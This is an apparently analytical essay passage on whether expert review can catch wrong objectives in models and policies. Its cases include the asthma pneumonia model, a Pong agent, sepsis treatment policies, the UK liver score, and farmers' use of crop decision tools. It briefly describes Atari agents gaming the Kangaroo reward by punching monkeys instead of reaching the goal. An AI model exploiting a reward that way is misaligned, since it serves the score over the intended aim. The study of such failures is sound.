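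Pneumonia patients with asthma did die at a lower rate than other patients, according to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. To use invented figures, suppose 20% of asthma patients would die at home and 5% would die in intensive care, compared with 10% of other patients. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, a model will correctly predict a 5% death rate for them. But a hospital that sent them home because of this prediction would raise their death rate from 5% to 20%.

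The modellers questioned the rule before any doctor did. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that they needed no medical training to do so. They asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors worked out why it was probably true. The case therefore shows domain experts explaining an oddity that others had spotted.

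The team knew how to correct the asthma error in the neural network, but rejected it because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. They chose a simpler statistical model. This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one number.

In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, asks what other bad patterns the readable rules had missed. The 2015 study offers a partial answer. Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients to train a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a score for each of 46 features and ten pairs of features:

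**Probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total score))**

A graph of each score shows whether the feature raises or lowers the risk. The model was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods Caruana and colleagues compared it with, and it again gave asthma patients a lower risk. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause but left it for further investigation. They could repair the asthma score by setting it to zero or redrawing its graph, but experts would have to determine the size of any increase in risk.

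The error was in the target measure. The model predicted deaths under the care that patients had received, while the hospital needed to know the risk without that care. A reward based on a poor stand-in measure can have the same problem. But this model had no reward and chose no treatments, and it would have become part of a policy only once someone added a rule for admitting patients. Caruana points out that the same predictions would suit an insurance company, so a reader can't call them wrong without knowing their purpose.

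The asthma error was also unusually easy to see because it appeared as a single statement that contradicted common knowledge, whereas a reward that omits labour produces no such statement.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Pong and other Atari games using named concepts instead of raw pixels. One part of the system lists the objects on the screen and their positions. Another calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose moves from these relations, and the researchers then copy it into a decision tree.

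The Pong tree chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found that the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

To confirm the fault, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing. Agents trained on the ordinary game then did no better than random play. The same happened to standard neural network agents, although saliency maps had suggested that they were attending to the ball and both paddles. The maps correctly included the opponent but did not show how much the agents depended on it. The researchers fixed the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The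 new agent could play both versions.

The agents may have had the right goal, returning the ball, and used the opponent to locate it. Delfosse and colleagues call this a misaligned goal, but the simpler description fits the evidence. An agent with a different goal would probably pursue it competently, whereas these agents failed once the opponent disappeared. The tree exposed an unreliable cue, which is closer to a model error than to an objective error.

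The objective was more clearly wrong in Kangaroo, another of the games. According to its documentation, a mother kangaroo is trying to reach her captive joey on the top floor. But punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The agents completed the level when they were given an extra reward for getting closer to the joey. Anyone who knew the aim could have seen this problem by watching the agents play, without reading the tree.

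The developers made these discoveries themselves and simulated the expert feedback used to correct the agents. Kohler and colleagues also report correcting faults in Atari agents by editing tree programs, but Delfosse was a co-author, so their report is not independent confirmation.

### Implausible treatment for sepsis

Critics of learned sepsis policies, including doctors, found many recommendations that made little clinical sense. Most of the causes lay outside the reward.

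In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained policies on hospital records and found that the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The fault came from the data, which had almost no records of such patients going untreated, so the program estimated that this rarely tried option might be better.

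Another of their policies could decide only whether to put a patient on a breathing machine, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors. The excess disappeared once the researchers let it choose fluids and vasopressors as well. The policy had overused breathing machines because it had no other treatment to choose, but a reviewer might have concluded that the reward favoured them.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) developed a more systematic way to find such faults. Their team, which included a doctor from Harvard Medical School, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code. They looked for rare and unusually aggressive recommendations, and for patients whose predicted outcomes were much better than their actual ones. Then they compared the simulated courses of treatment with the patients' medical notes.

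One patient was recovering well after heart surgery. For patients in the same state, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial dose of vasopressor. Doctors had given the recommended combination in six of 632 cases. All six patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the usual treatment, but the policy did not account for how little evidence six patients provide. If the rare treatment were no better than the usual one, all six would still survive about 60% of the time (0.92⁶).

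The system also predicted that patients would leave intensive care while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. Of the simulated stays that ended in survival, 53% ended this way, compared with 5% of those in the records. Ji and colleagues suspected the data processing, in which the developers had cut off long stays after 20 four-hour blocks and recorded the patient's eventual outcome as if it had come immediately afterwards.

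They only suspected a problem with the objective. One man with advanced lung cancer later received care aimed only at comfort. His doctors might already have been aiming for comfort while he was in intensive care, when the policy was still optimizing for survival.

### A disputed objection to the reward

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) directly criticized the AI Clinician's objective in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained their own version and plotted its recommendations for one patient. The policy recommended no treatment for hours at a time while the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum. They blamed the method of evaluation, the use of four-hour blocks, and a reward that counted survival but gave no credit for keeping blood pressure up. The four-hour blocks can't explain this example, because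 their version used one-hour intervals.

The AI Clinician's developers rejected the criticism in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), replying that a single "cherry-picked" patient, treated by a different model, proved nothing about theirs. The patient's doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests they had a reason that was not recorded. The developers also defended the reward, because trials had found no difference in death rates between blood pressure targets, and improving short-term readings can worsen long-term survival. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) similarly warns that rewarding blood pressure alone could lead to excessive vasopressor doses.

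This exchange shows how hard it is to judge whether an expert's objection is correct. Jeter and colleagues may have found a term missing from the objective, but if Komorowski and colleagues were right, the objection to the reward was mistaken and acting on it might have harmed patients.

The two teams also disagreed about an explanation of the policy. Komorowski and colleagues had ranked readings by how well they predicted whether the policy would give a drug, and concluded that it relied on sensible ones. Jeter and colleagues responded by describing an imaginary policy that withdraws treatment from patients who have many other illnesses. The ranking would put other illnesses near the top, which sounds sensible, but it wouldn't show that the policy stops treating those patients. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method's only purpose was to identify the important readings. But a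 reader who took such a ranking as evidence of good treatment would trust the policy without good reason.

### When the evaluation is wrong

Researchers can't try an unproven policy on patients, so they estimate its results from existing records. A common method gives each patient's outcome this weight:

**Weight = product over all decisions of (policy's probability of the treatment given ÷ doctors' probability of it)**

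If a policy always picks the same treatment in a given patient state, a single disagreement with the doctors reduces that patient's weight in the evaluation to zero. Even if the policy and the doctors agreed 70% of the time, independently at each decision, only about 1% of patients with 13 decisions would have a nonzero weight. In Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 test, an average of 25 out of 3,855 patients did, and their stays were much shorter than usual.

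This method made a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appear better than the doctors, because it counted only patients well enough to need neither. A doctor who finds that result absurd has exposed an error in the evaluation, but not necessarily in the policy's objective. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a similar failure in a sepsis simulator, where researchers could check the estimates against actual results. The standard methods gave an optimistic estimate for a policy that then performed poorly in the simulator.

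The policies were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and trained a policy, then repeated the process four times with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on about 26% of treatment choices. A doctor who had reviewed the first policy would have learned little about the others.

### Sudden changes in dose

The sepsis case most like a missing labour cost is in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020). The team, which included a researcher from Bradford Royal Infirmary, knew that doctors change vasopressor doses gradually because a sudden change can cause dangerous blood pressure or heart rhythms. They adapted an earlier learned policy and counted how often it jumped between no vasopressor and the top dose, the largest change possible. The policy recommended at least one such jump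 for 35% of 2,160 patients, while doctors had made one for 2.6%.

The researchers gave the policy information about the previous dose and penalised these jumps during training. The share fell to 7.9%, still three times the doctors' rate. They made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the fault came from the missing penalty and how much from the missing information. The original policy had a higher estimated value than the safer one, so reviewers relying on that score would have favoured the policy with more jumps.

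The researchers found the fault by checking the policy's doses against a known clinical rule, without needing an explanation of how it chose them.

Jia and colleagues also report that death rates were lowest when doctors' doses matched the policy's, which they present as evidence that their policies were effective. But Gottesman and colleagues had already found the same pattern for a random policy and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so the pattern doesn't show whether a policy is good. Jia's team had noticed one fault but still relied on weak evidence of the policy's overall quality.

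### Outside doctors and a liver score

Since 2018, the UK's scheme for allocating donated livers has offered them to most patients according to expected benefit. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes how the scheme combines predictions of survival on the waiting list and after a transplant. Outside doctors objected to problems with the scheme's results in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023).

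The AI Snake Oil newsletter article *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* reports liver specialist Palak Trivedi's objection that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Patient groups had also warned about the bias. According to the article, people could understand how the algorithm behaved without knowing how it worked internally.

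Critics and defenders of the score disagree about whether this is an error in the objective. After the scheme began, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell, and death rates became more equal across age groups. Defenders also argue that younger patients with liver cancer do poorly after early transplants. The score is not a policy learned by trial and reward, but outside experts and patients did challenge what it favours.

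### Why these cases can't give a success rate

| Case | Who found the fault | What they examined | Was the objective wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Modellers, with doctors explaining it | A readable rule | Yes, but in a prediction model |
| Pong | Developers | A decision tree | Probably not |
| Minimal sepsis treatment | Researchers who trained the policy | Its recommendations | No |
| Rare, aggressive sepsis doses | Outside team with a doctor | Simulated treatment and medical notes | No, mainly too little data |
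| Untreated low blood pressure | Outside team | Recommendations for one patient | Disputed |
| Sudden dose changes | Researchers who adapted the policy | Changes in dose | Partly |
| Liver score | Outside doctors and patients | Scores and their effects | Disputed |

Published cases don't show how often reviews catch faults, because researchers have a reason to publish a striking fault, while a review that misses one usually leaves nothing to report. Ten published discoveries could come from 12 reviews of faulty policies, a hit rate of 83%, or from 500, a hit rate of 2%. Misses are found only when someone looks again. For example, the rules from the 1990s exposed the asthma pattern but not the patterns for chest pain and lung disease, which Caruana and colleagues noticed about 20 years later.

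Most of the people who found the faults had also built, rebuilt or adapted the system they were examining. They could test a suspicion by hiding an opponent or searching thousands of records for similar cases. An agronomist with a printed decision tree could not run either kind of test.

None of these reports includes a count of the patterns or policies that reviewers wrongly rejected. Caruana and colleagues trained another model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It predicted a lower risk for people who had made 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year. Many of them were dialysis patients who were already getting regular care, so a reviewer who mistook the pattern for an error and deleted it would have made the predictions worse.

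One well-confirmed case is enough to show that reading a model can expose a fault, and how. The asthma case shows that it can expose a wrong target measure. In Pong, a surprising test in a decision tree led to an experiment that confirmed the fault, and then to a repair. Ji and colleagues' method suits a policy too large to read in full because it directs experts to the most extreme recommendations and gives them the patient's full story.

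Calculating a success rate would require researchers to record every review, including those of sound policies. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses a comparison that could help. Experts rated the possible treatments for each patient, and the study compares how often doctors chose the highest-rated one with how often they would have chosen it by always following the AI. If doctors choose it less often than they would by always following the AI, they lose more by rejecting good advice than they gain by catching bad advice.

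## Why farmers did or did not use crop decision tools

The history of crop decision tools includes plenty of failures, whereas published discoveries of faults leave out the reviews that found nothing. Since the 1970s, researchers have offered farmers computed recommendations for tasks such as planting, spraying and fertilising, then tried to work out why so few farmers used them. The farmers knew their own fields, had their own money at stake and were free to refuse.

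Farmers could read many of the rules in these tools. Rossi, Caffi and colleagues (2023) count intervention thresholds and decision rules among the tools for pest control in *Sharing decision‑making tools for pest management may foster implementation*. A threshold might be to spray once there are more than five insects on a plant, and anyone who knows the crop can judge whether that makes sense. If experts tend to reject readable policies with the wrong objective, low use could be a sign that the tools had wrong objectives. But farmers may also have ignored the tools for reasons unrelated to their objectives.

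### Tools that replace a decision and tools that inform it

For about 25 years, developers expected crop decision tools to become standard once farmers had computers. By 2002, most farmers in industrialised countries had them. *Probing the enigma of the decision support system for farmers* (2002) cites a figure of 75% for Australian grain growers. Hundreds of affordable packages were also available, but use of the tools had not grown with computer ownership, so a lack of computers could not be the main reason farmers didn't use them.

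McCown (2002) compared nine development efforts and 14 products. Some tools worked out the best course of action and recommended it. McCown calls such a tool a proxy for the manager's decision process, because it weighs the options in the manager's place. Some of the most elaborate were expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, and farmers did not use them. Farmers made more use of tools that fed into their own decisions, either by giving them information that is hard to get from experience or by offering a powerful way to reason about a problem.

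In an invented example, one tool recommends applying 40 kg of nitrogen on Tuesday. Another estimates that the soil still holds 60 kg and that extra nitrogen would have raised the yield in three of the past ten seasons. The first tool needs built-in assumptions about what a trip across the field costs and how much risk is acceptable, while a farmer using the second judges both for themselves.

McCown sees the unused expert systems as evidence that family farmers resist having their decisions bypassed. But farmers would also leave these systems unused if they disagreed with the objectives built into the recommendations, whereas a tool that only informs a decision lets the farmer choose the objective. Comparing past projects cannot distinguish between these explanations. Learned policies such as AI 1 are what McCown calls proxies, because they produce a dose without letting farmers account for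 their own costs.

Matthews, Schwarz and colleagues (2008), in *Wither agricultural DSS?*, found a similar preference for information over recommendations. In 1999 they had a market research agency survey land agents, estate managers and other land-use professionals about planning software, and about 60 replied. Of these, 54% thought information on sustainability would be useful, 39% wanted help with trade-offs between objectives, and 21% wanted the software to find the best plan for a single objective. In their work, 95% relied on personal judgement and 5% used decision support software.

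Some farmers stopped using a tool because they had learned what it could teach them. McCown found that this happened in many cases and that the farmers lost nothing by stopping. Matthews and colleagues describe the same pattern with tools that did one complex calculation for a farmer. A developer who saw only the falling number of users could easily have mistaken this success for rejection.

Some farmers benefited from a tool without running it themselves. McCown describes a return to an older arrangement in which an expert runs the simulator and discusses the results with the farmer. This may also make a wrong objective easier to find, because an adviser sees a tool's recommendations for many farms and is more likely to notice if they are all skewed in the same direction.

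### What people said when researchers asked

*Decision support systems in Australian agriculture*, by Nguyen, Wegener and Russell, reports a 2005 email survey of 23 specialists in these tools, 19 of whom replied to its open questions. The specialists agreed that farmers had been very slow to adopt the tools, and one called adoption "abysmal". A common explanation was that farmers could make good decisions without them. Respondents also blamed complicated design, poor marketing, farmers' discomfort with computers and a lack of time to learn software that a farmer might need only twice a year.

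Nguyen and colleagues list "mismatched objectives between developers and users" as one of seven obstacles in their summary. The replies they quote are mostly about a mismatch in approach, with scientists building tools around how they would decide themselves. The specialists warned that a tool has to reflect the farmer's objective in making a decision, but none of the quoted replies on non-use describes a tool that optimised for the wrong thing.

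These views came from people who worked on such tools, not from the farmers who had rejected them. For *Decision support tools for agriculture* (2016), Rose, Sutherland and colleagues surveyed 244 farmers face to face in seven areas of England and Wales, then held longer interviews with 45 farmers and 33 advisers. They counted paper guides and phone apps as tools, as well as software.

About half the farmers (49%) used some kind of tool, and 28% named software among the tools they found most useful. All 33 advisers used tools regularly. The researchers listed 395 tools available in the UK, but the farmers and advisers named only 73 that they used. Each farmer could name no more than three, so some of the unnamed tools probably had users too. Still, many farmers had never heard of most of these tools, so they can't have rejected them because of what they were designed to do.

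From the interviews, Rose and colleagues drew 15 factors that affect use:

- **The tool and its source:** performance, ease of use, cost, trust, relevance to the farm, and marketing.
- **The user and the farm:** habit, age, computer education, size of farm and type of farming.
- **Other people and circumstances:** recommendations from peers, compatibility between farmer and adviser, practical conditions such as phone signal, and compliance with regulations.

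Disagreement with a tool's aim is not on the list, although it could be part of performance or relevance. One arable adviser asked how a tool would benefit the business financially, and a tool built for another aim would fail that test. Complaints about relevance were more often about local conditions. One farmer described what would be a model error. He doubted how accurate any tool could be because rainfall differed greatly between his three farms.

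The statistics also suggest that farmers' reasons had little to do with the tools' objectives. In Rose and colleagues' analysis, a farmer's odds of using any tool (the chance of using one divided by the chance of not using one) fell by about 60% with every 20 years of age. A dairy farmer's odds were about a seventh of a cereal farmer's. The type of farm could affect whether a tool's aims suit its user, but the interviews suggest simpler explanations. Older farmers were less comfortable with computers, and an upland farmer with 200 ewes thought a tool was not worth the bother.

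*Drivers and barriers to DSS adoption in European crop protection* (Furiosi, Marinko and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey about pest management tools, with replies from 78 users and 29 non-users. Only seven of the non-users were farmers. A statistical method sorted the non-users into two groups by their answers. The most common reason for not using a tool was not being a farmer in one group and not knowing about the tools in the other, with about five people giving each reason. Other non-users saw no need for a tool, had no chance to try one, could not find one for their crops, or thought small farms could not afford one.

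The second survey, reported in *Overcoming Barriers to the Adoption of Decision Support Systems* (2025), covered 31 farmers and 94 advisers, researchers and developers at workshops in 11 countries. Participants chose among ways of overcoming eight barriers known from earlier work, including lack of trust, lack of experience and unwillingness to pay. None of the barriers was about goals and every question had a fixed set of answers, so a farmer who thought a tool had the wrong goal could not say so in the survey.

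Work on crop decision tools tends to assume that the tools are sound and the problem is getting farmers to use them. Furiosi and colleagues give this some support, citing studies in which following a tool's advice could have cut sprays by between 24% and 75%, depending on the crop and disease. Spraying less saves farmers money and is also a goal of European policy, but a farmer who fears losing a crop may weigh it differently than policymakers do. Researchers who measure a tool's success by how many sprays it saves are unlikely to ask whether that is the right aim.

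About three-quarters of the farmers at the workshops said they would help develop a new tool, which would give them a chance to question its objective before anyone built it. They were probably keener than most farmers, since they had chosen to attend. When asked how much detail about a pest risk and the proposed response they would find most trustworthy, only about four of the 31 chose a very detailed description. The question was about trust, so the answers can't show which level of detail would help farmers notice a mistake.

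### CottonLOGIC and users who changed the tool

*A qualitative case study of the adoption and use...* (Mackrell, Kerr and von Hellens, 2009) examines how people used CottonLOGIC, a decision support system for the Australian cotton industry, whereas surveys usually record only whether people use a tool. It draws on theories of how people decide to adopt an innovation and of how they reshape a technology by using it.

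The participants who had the most success with CottonLOGIC thought about how they were using it and adapted it to their changing needs, often in ways its developers had not expected. Everyone used the same software, so the differences in success came at least partly from the users and their circumstances.

Farmers might use a tool in an unexpected way because its objective is wrong. Suppose a grower finds that a tool's spraying advice ignores a cost, and so uses the software only to record pest counts. A survey would count the grower as a satisfied user, and the developers would not hear about the fault unless they asked. But the grower might also never have wanted advice, only a place to keep records. Mackrell and colleagues describe people adapting the system to changing needs, which is not evidence that its original aim was wrong.

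### How much each reason weighs

The reasons people gave for not using tools fall into five groups: cost and time, no need for help, poor fit with routine, distrust of the science, and disagreement with the aim. Of these surveys, only the one by Matthews and colleagues counted answers across a full range of reasons. They asked why respondents might not consider a new software system and let them tick several answers. Excluding two people who gave no reason, respondents gave 100 answers in total.

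| Reason | Answers in 1999 (of 100) | Evidence from other surveys | Rough share of non-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and time | 49 | Cost was among the factors mentioned most to Rose and colleagues; lack of time came up in Nguyen and colleagues' survey | A third to a half |
| No need for help | 18 | A common reply to Nguyen and colleagues | About a fifth |
| Poor fit with routine | 18 | Habit, computer skills and working outdoors in Rose and colleagues' interviews | About a fifth |
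| Distrust of the science | 3 | Advisers wanted to know the evidence behind a tool | Up to a fifth |
| Disagreement with the aim | Not an option | One of seven obstacles listed by Nguyen and colleagues | Probably under a tenth |

Of the other 12 answers, eight were that the respondent's needs were too specialised and four were "other". Even if all 12 reflected an objection to the software's aim, that would be about one answer in eight.

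The shares in the last column are judgements, and the groups are not clearly separate. The most common answer in 1999, from 26 people, was that their only concern was weighing the cost against the benefit. The table lists this answer under cost, but some of these people may have expected little benefit. Lack of need could deserve a larger share, since 91% of respondents were very or fairly satisfied with their current methods. The respondents had not tried the software they were asked about. They also managed land or advised on it professionally, so their budgets and habits may have differed from those of family farmers.

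Distrust is especially hard to measure. In 1999, only three people mentioned a bad experience with earlier software, but 31% were sceptical when asked how they would react to claims about the new system. People can also distrust a tool without that being why they don't use it. In Furiosi and colleagues' survey, about three-quarters of one group of non-users had little trust in the tools' output, but that group's most common reason for not using the tools was not knowing about them.

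A wrong objective could also lie behind the reasons in the other groups. A farmer offered AI 1's plan might refuse because eight applications take too long. A survey would record this as a lack of time, although the cause is that the reward leaves out the cost of labour. A farmer who thinks a spraying tool's advice is too risky for the crop might tick "lack of trust". Disagreement with a tool's aims could therefore be more common than farmers' stated reasons suggest.

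But use also changes while a tool's objective stays the same. Matthews and colleagues report that UK farmers took up nutrient management tools in significant numbers only in zones where breaking nitrate rules brought financial penalties. Price matters too. A grant persuaded some Welsh farmers in Rose and colleagues' study to buy software, and Furiosi and colleagues cite *Decision Support Systems adoption in pesticide management* (Akaka, García-Gallego and colleagues, 2024) among the evidence that larger farms are more willing and able to invest. If most non-users had objected to the tools' objectives, penalties and grants should have made less difference, although a large enough incentive can persuade people to use a tool they disagree with.

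Researchers could directly measure how a wrong objective affects farmers' use of a tool. They would give similar farmers the same software, free and already set up, but half would get a version with a sound objective and half a version with a deliberately wrong one. Any difference in use would then be due to the objective or to chance.

### What non-use can show

Suppose that 80% of farmers would not use a tool whatever its objective, and that a wrong objective would put off a quarter of the rest. Non-use would then be 80% for a tool with the right objective and 85% for a tool with the wrong one. As a warning of a wrong objective, non-use would have a hit rate of 85%, a false-alarm rate of 80%, and a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.2. A developer who thought there was a 50% chance that a tool's objective was wrong, and then learned that one farmer did not use it, should raise that estimate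 only to about 52%.

A larger sample of farmers would help if the developer knew the normal rate of non-use. Among 400 farmers, chance would typically move the rate by about two percentage points, so a rise in non-use from 80% to 85% would be noticeable. But the normal rate varies far more than this with other factors, such as the type of farm. In Rose and colleagues' survey, dairy farmers' odds of using a tool were a seventh of cereal farmers' odds. With that ratio, if 20% of cereal farmers used a tool, fewer than 4% of dairy farmers would. A developer could easily mistake such a difference for a fault in the objective.

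Using a tool does not reliably show that a farmer approves of it either. Rose and colleagues found that many farmers and advisers used a nutrient-planning program that they considered needlessly complicated. One adviser sometimes wanted to throw it out of the window but kept it because it helped with inspections. In Furiosi and colleagues' survey, 25 of the 78 users belonged to groups that mostly rated the tools' reliability and usefulness middling or low.

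The developers of a UK pest-planning tool improved it in response to users' feedback and released it for free. *An online integrated pest management tool* (2025) reports that 1,096 registered users created 1,746 plans within 12 months, so low use is not inevitable. But these counts don't show whether farmers followed their plans or asked what the plans left out.

Matthews and colleagues learned more about their land-use planning system by holding a workshop in which land managers and other practitioners drew up their own plans for the same problem, compared them with the system's and commented on the differences. The participants also described practical limits the system should respect and agreed on measures for judging a plan. As a result, the developers changed one of the planning tools and substantially revised the problem they had set the system to solve. They could have learned from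 a count of users that something was wrong, but not what to change.

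## What farmers' overrides showed about the aims of the tools

Researchers followed three crop decision systems closely enough to show what farmers rejected and why. Danish cereal farmers and Australian cotton growers rejected advice to use less pesticide. In the third case, Australian grain farmers got a simulator for testing their own plans instead of recommendations.

### Danish farmers who wanted a higher dose

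Crop Protection Online recommends pesticide treatments for individual fields. The farmer first walks through the field and records the weeds, pests and diseases. The system uses these records to work out whether spraying is necessary and to suggest products and doses. The system grew out of Danish government plans to cut pesticide use, and its introductory guide gives its purpose as controlling weeds, pests and diseases "with a minimum input of pesticides".

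About 800 farmers used Planteværn Online directly in 2007, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's evaluation, *Vurdering af Planteværn Onlines økonomiske og miljømæssige effekt*. That was about 3% of farms with more than 20 hectares, although the evaluators thought 30% to 50% could use a tool of this kind. Advisers also used it for their general recommendations, but nobody had measured how many farmers it reached that way.

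Use was low even though the system worked in trials. Its advice controlled weeds satisfactorily, and the results suggested that herbicide use could be cut by at least 40%. After deducting the cost of scouting, the evaluators estimated yearly savings of 137 kroner per hectare in winter cereals and 54 in spring barley. Confidence in the system's technical content was also generally high.

To find out how farmers made spraying decisions, the evaluators collected 746 questionnaires and held four focus groups. They identified three styles: some farmers were system-oriented, some relied on experience and some looked to advisers. *Decision support systems* (Jørgensen, Noe and colleagues, 2007) adds that each group needs different information. None of the three styles matched the values built into the tool or the work it required.

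The tool treats spraying as an economic decision about one field. Farmers weighed spraying together with machinery, labour and their other jobs. Most cared more about avoiding disruption, such as extra work, an unacceptably low yield or a field that looked bad enough to hurt their professional pride. More than 75% of the farmers who knew the tool said they had no time for the scouting and that the tool did not fit the way they made decisions.

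Some of this is an error in the objective, because the tool left out things its users wanted. The clearest example is a request to let the acceptable weed level vary with the crop rotation. A weed that does little harm this year may leave seeds that grow in next year's crop, so a farmer can reasonably want a cleaner field than this year's harvest alone justifies.

Many farmers also wanted slightly higher doses than necessary, in case the weather weakened the spray. That preference combines the aim of avoiding a very bad year with the belief that a higher dose helps to do so. The following invented incomes, in kroner per hectare, separate the aim from the belief.

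| Dose | Normal year (4 in 5) | Bad year (1 in 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Higher, if it protects the crop in bad years | 4,900 | 4,300 | 4,780 |
| Higher, if it does not | 4,900 | 3,900 | 4,700 |

If the higher dose works as insurance, a cautious farmer could sensibly give up 20 kroner in average income to gain 300 in a bad year. If it doesn't, the farmer loses 100 kroner every year and is no safer. The evaluators analysed past trials and found that economic certainty did not increase with the dose and, if anything, fell. The farmers' aim was reasonable, but the trials contradicted their belief that higher doses would achieve it. Adding a reward for certainty to the tool's objective would therefore not have justified those doses. The recommended doses were already close to the most profitable level, and in some situations too high.

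The trial results may not hold for every farm. The evaluators expected whole fields to contain more weed species than the trial plots, and so probably to need more herbicide. A farmer who thought the recommended dose was too low for a particular field could have been right, but that would point to an error in the model rather than a wrong objective.

The evaluators learned about the mismatch in values by studying how farmers made decisions, not by asking them to read the tool's rules. A farmer could have checked every spraying threshold and found it sensible, since nothing in the rules covers a busy week or the embarrassment of a weedy field. But the evaluators did not ask a separate group to review the rules, so we can't tell from the study how much that would have revealed.

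They also tested prototypes that replaced scouting with regional disease data, climate information and the farmer's memory of weeds from previous years. In two years of national trials, the prototypes raised pesticide use only slightly. The trials measured how well the prototypes worked in the field, not how many farmers would adopt them, so they did not test whether lack of time was the real obstacle. Of the farmers who did not know the system, 86% said they would rather talk to their local adviser than use one like it.

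### Australian cotton growers who kept their early sprays

In the 1980s, SIRATAC advised Australian growers of irrigated cotton on when to spray against insects, using samples from each part of the farm. According to an economic evaluation published by Australia's Cotton Research and Development Corporation, SIRATAC and its successors were meant to help growers apply the minimum amount of insecticide at the time of greatest need.

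Larsen's *SIRATAC Database uses and Siratac Ltd. Developments* reports that growers used the system on 1,100 hectares in 1980 and 51,000 in 1987, although the area fell from 48,000 to 32,000 in 1986. By 1987, about a quarter of the industry was using it and 35% had used it at some time, so nearly three in ten of those who had tried it had stopped. Larsen worked for Siratac Ltd, which ran the system, and acknowledged complaints that entering the data was complex and slow.

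*SIRATAC Pest Management Trials* (1988) reports that most users declined a dynamic spraying threshold, which they could choose early in the season instead of the standard one. The dynamic threshold rose if the crop was early and would lose no yield, so the grower tolerated more insects. It returned to the standard level if the crop was late or would lose yield. Using the dynamic threshold normally avoided one or two early sprays.

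Declining one option in a tool is more informative than not using the tool at all. These growers had already accepted the computer, the sampling and the standard thresholds, so a general dislike of software is unlikely to explain why they declined the dynamic thresholds. They probably objected to something about the dynamic thresholds themselves, and early crop protection was controversial in the industry.

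The stated aim of the dynamic thresholds was to maintain yield and quality without delaying the harvest unacceptably, which most growers would presumably share. But the thresholds relied on the assumption that cotton can make up for early insect damage, and a small disagreement about this would be enough to change a grower's decision. Suppose skipping two sprays saves the value of 0.2 bales of cotton per hectare. On a crop of seven bales, a loss of 3% (0.21 bales) would cancel the saving. A grower who expected to lose 5% would refuse the option even though they shared the designers' aim.

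### Were the cotton growers right?

*Development Officers for SIRATAC*, a report from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes 20 trials between 1985 and 1988 that compared standard thresholds with higher early ones. Under the higher thresholds, the Australian variety Siokra yielded at least as much as under the standard ones, while the variety DP90 often yielded less. The higher thresholds tended to be more profitable for Siokra but not for DP90.

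The researchers also analysed 24 experiments, including some in which people removed fruit by hand, and found that crops yielding 5 to 6 bales per hectare could make up for early damage, but crops yielding 7 or more could not. They suggest two reasons. A low-yielding crop may shed many of its young fruit anyway, because of bad weather or poor management, so insects may take only fruit that the plant would have lost. Early damage can also let the leaves keep growing for longer, which helps a crop that has too few leaves to catch all the sunlight.

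The researchers advised against raising thresholds above the lower end of their range, except for Siokra crops expected to yield less than 7.5 bales. By this standard, growers of high-yielding DP90 were right to refuse the dynamic option, but growers of lower-yielding Siokra probably paid for sprays they did not need.

Yields of 5 to 6 bales had been common a decade or more earlier, so the assumption that cotton recovers may have been sound at first and become outdated as yields rose. The Iowa simulator has a similar weakness, since its yields match 1999 better than the present.

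Later research moved back towards the designers' view. CSIRO's *Management of early season damage and secondary pests in cotton* covers a project from 1999 to 2002 that included 38 experiments on growers' farms. Cotton in warm regions recovered fully when its growing tips were damaged once, but lost about 8% of its yield when they were damaged twice. In the hot Emerald region, a single round of damage reduced yield by about 9%, though not consistently. In cool regions, a single round often had no clear effect, but two rounds reduced yield by about 19%. The researchers concluded that cotton can recover well in most regions. CRDC's *Predicting and Enhancing Cotton Compensation Following Pest Damage* (2003) reported that cotton could recover from more insect damage than the industry's thresholds then allowed.

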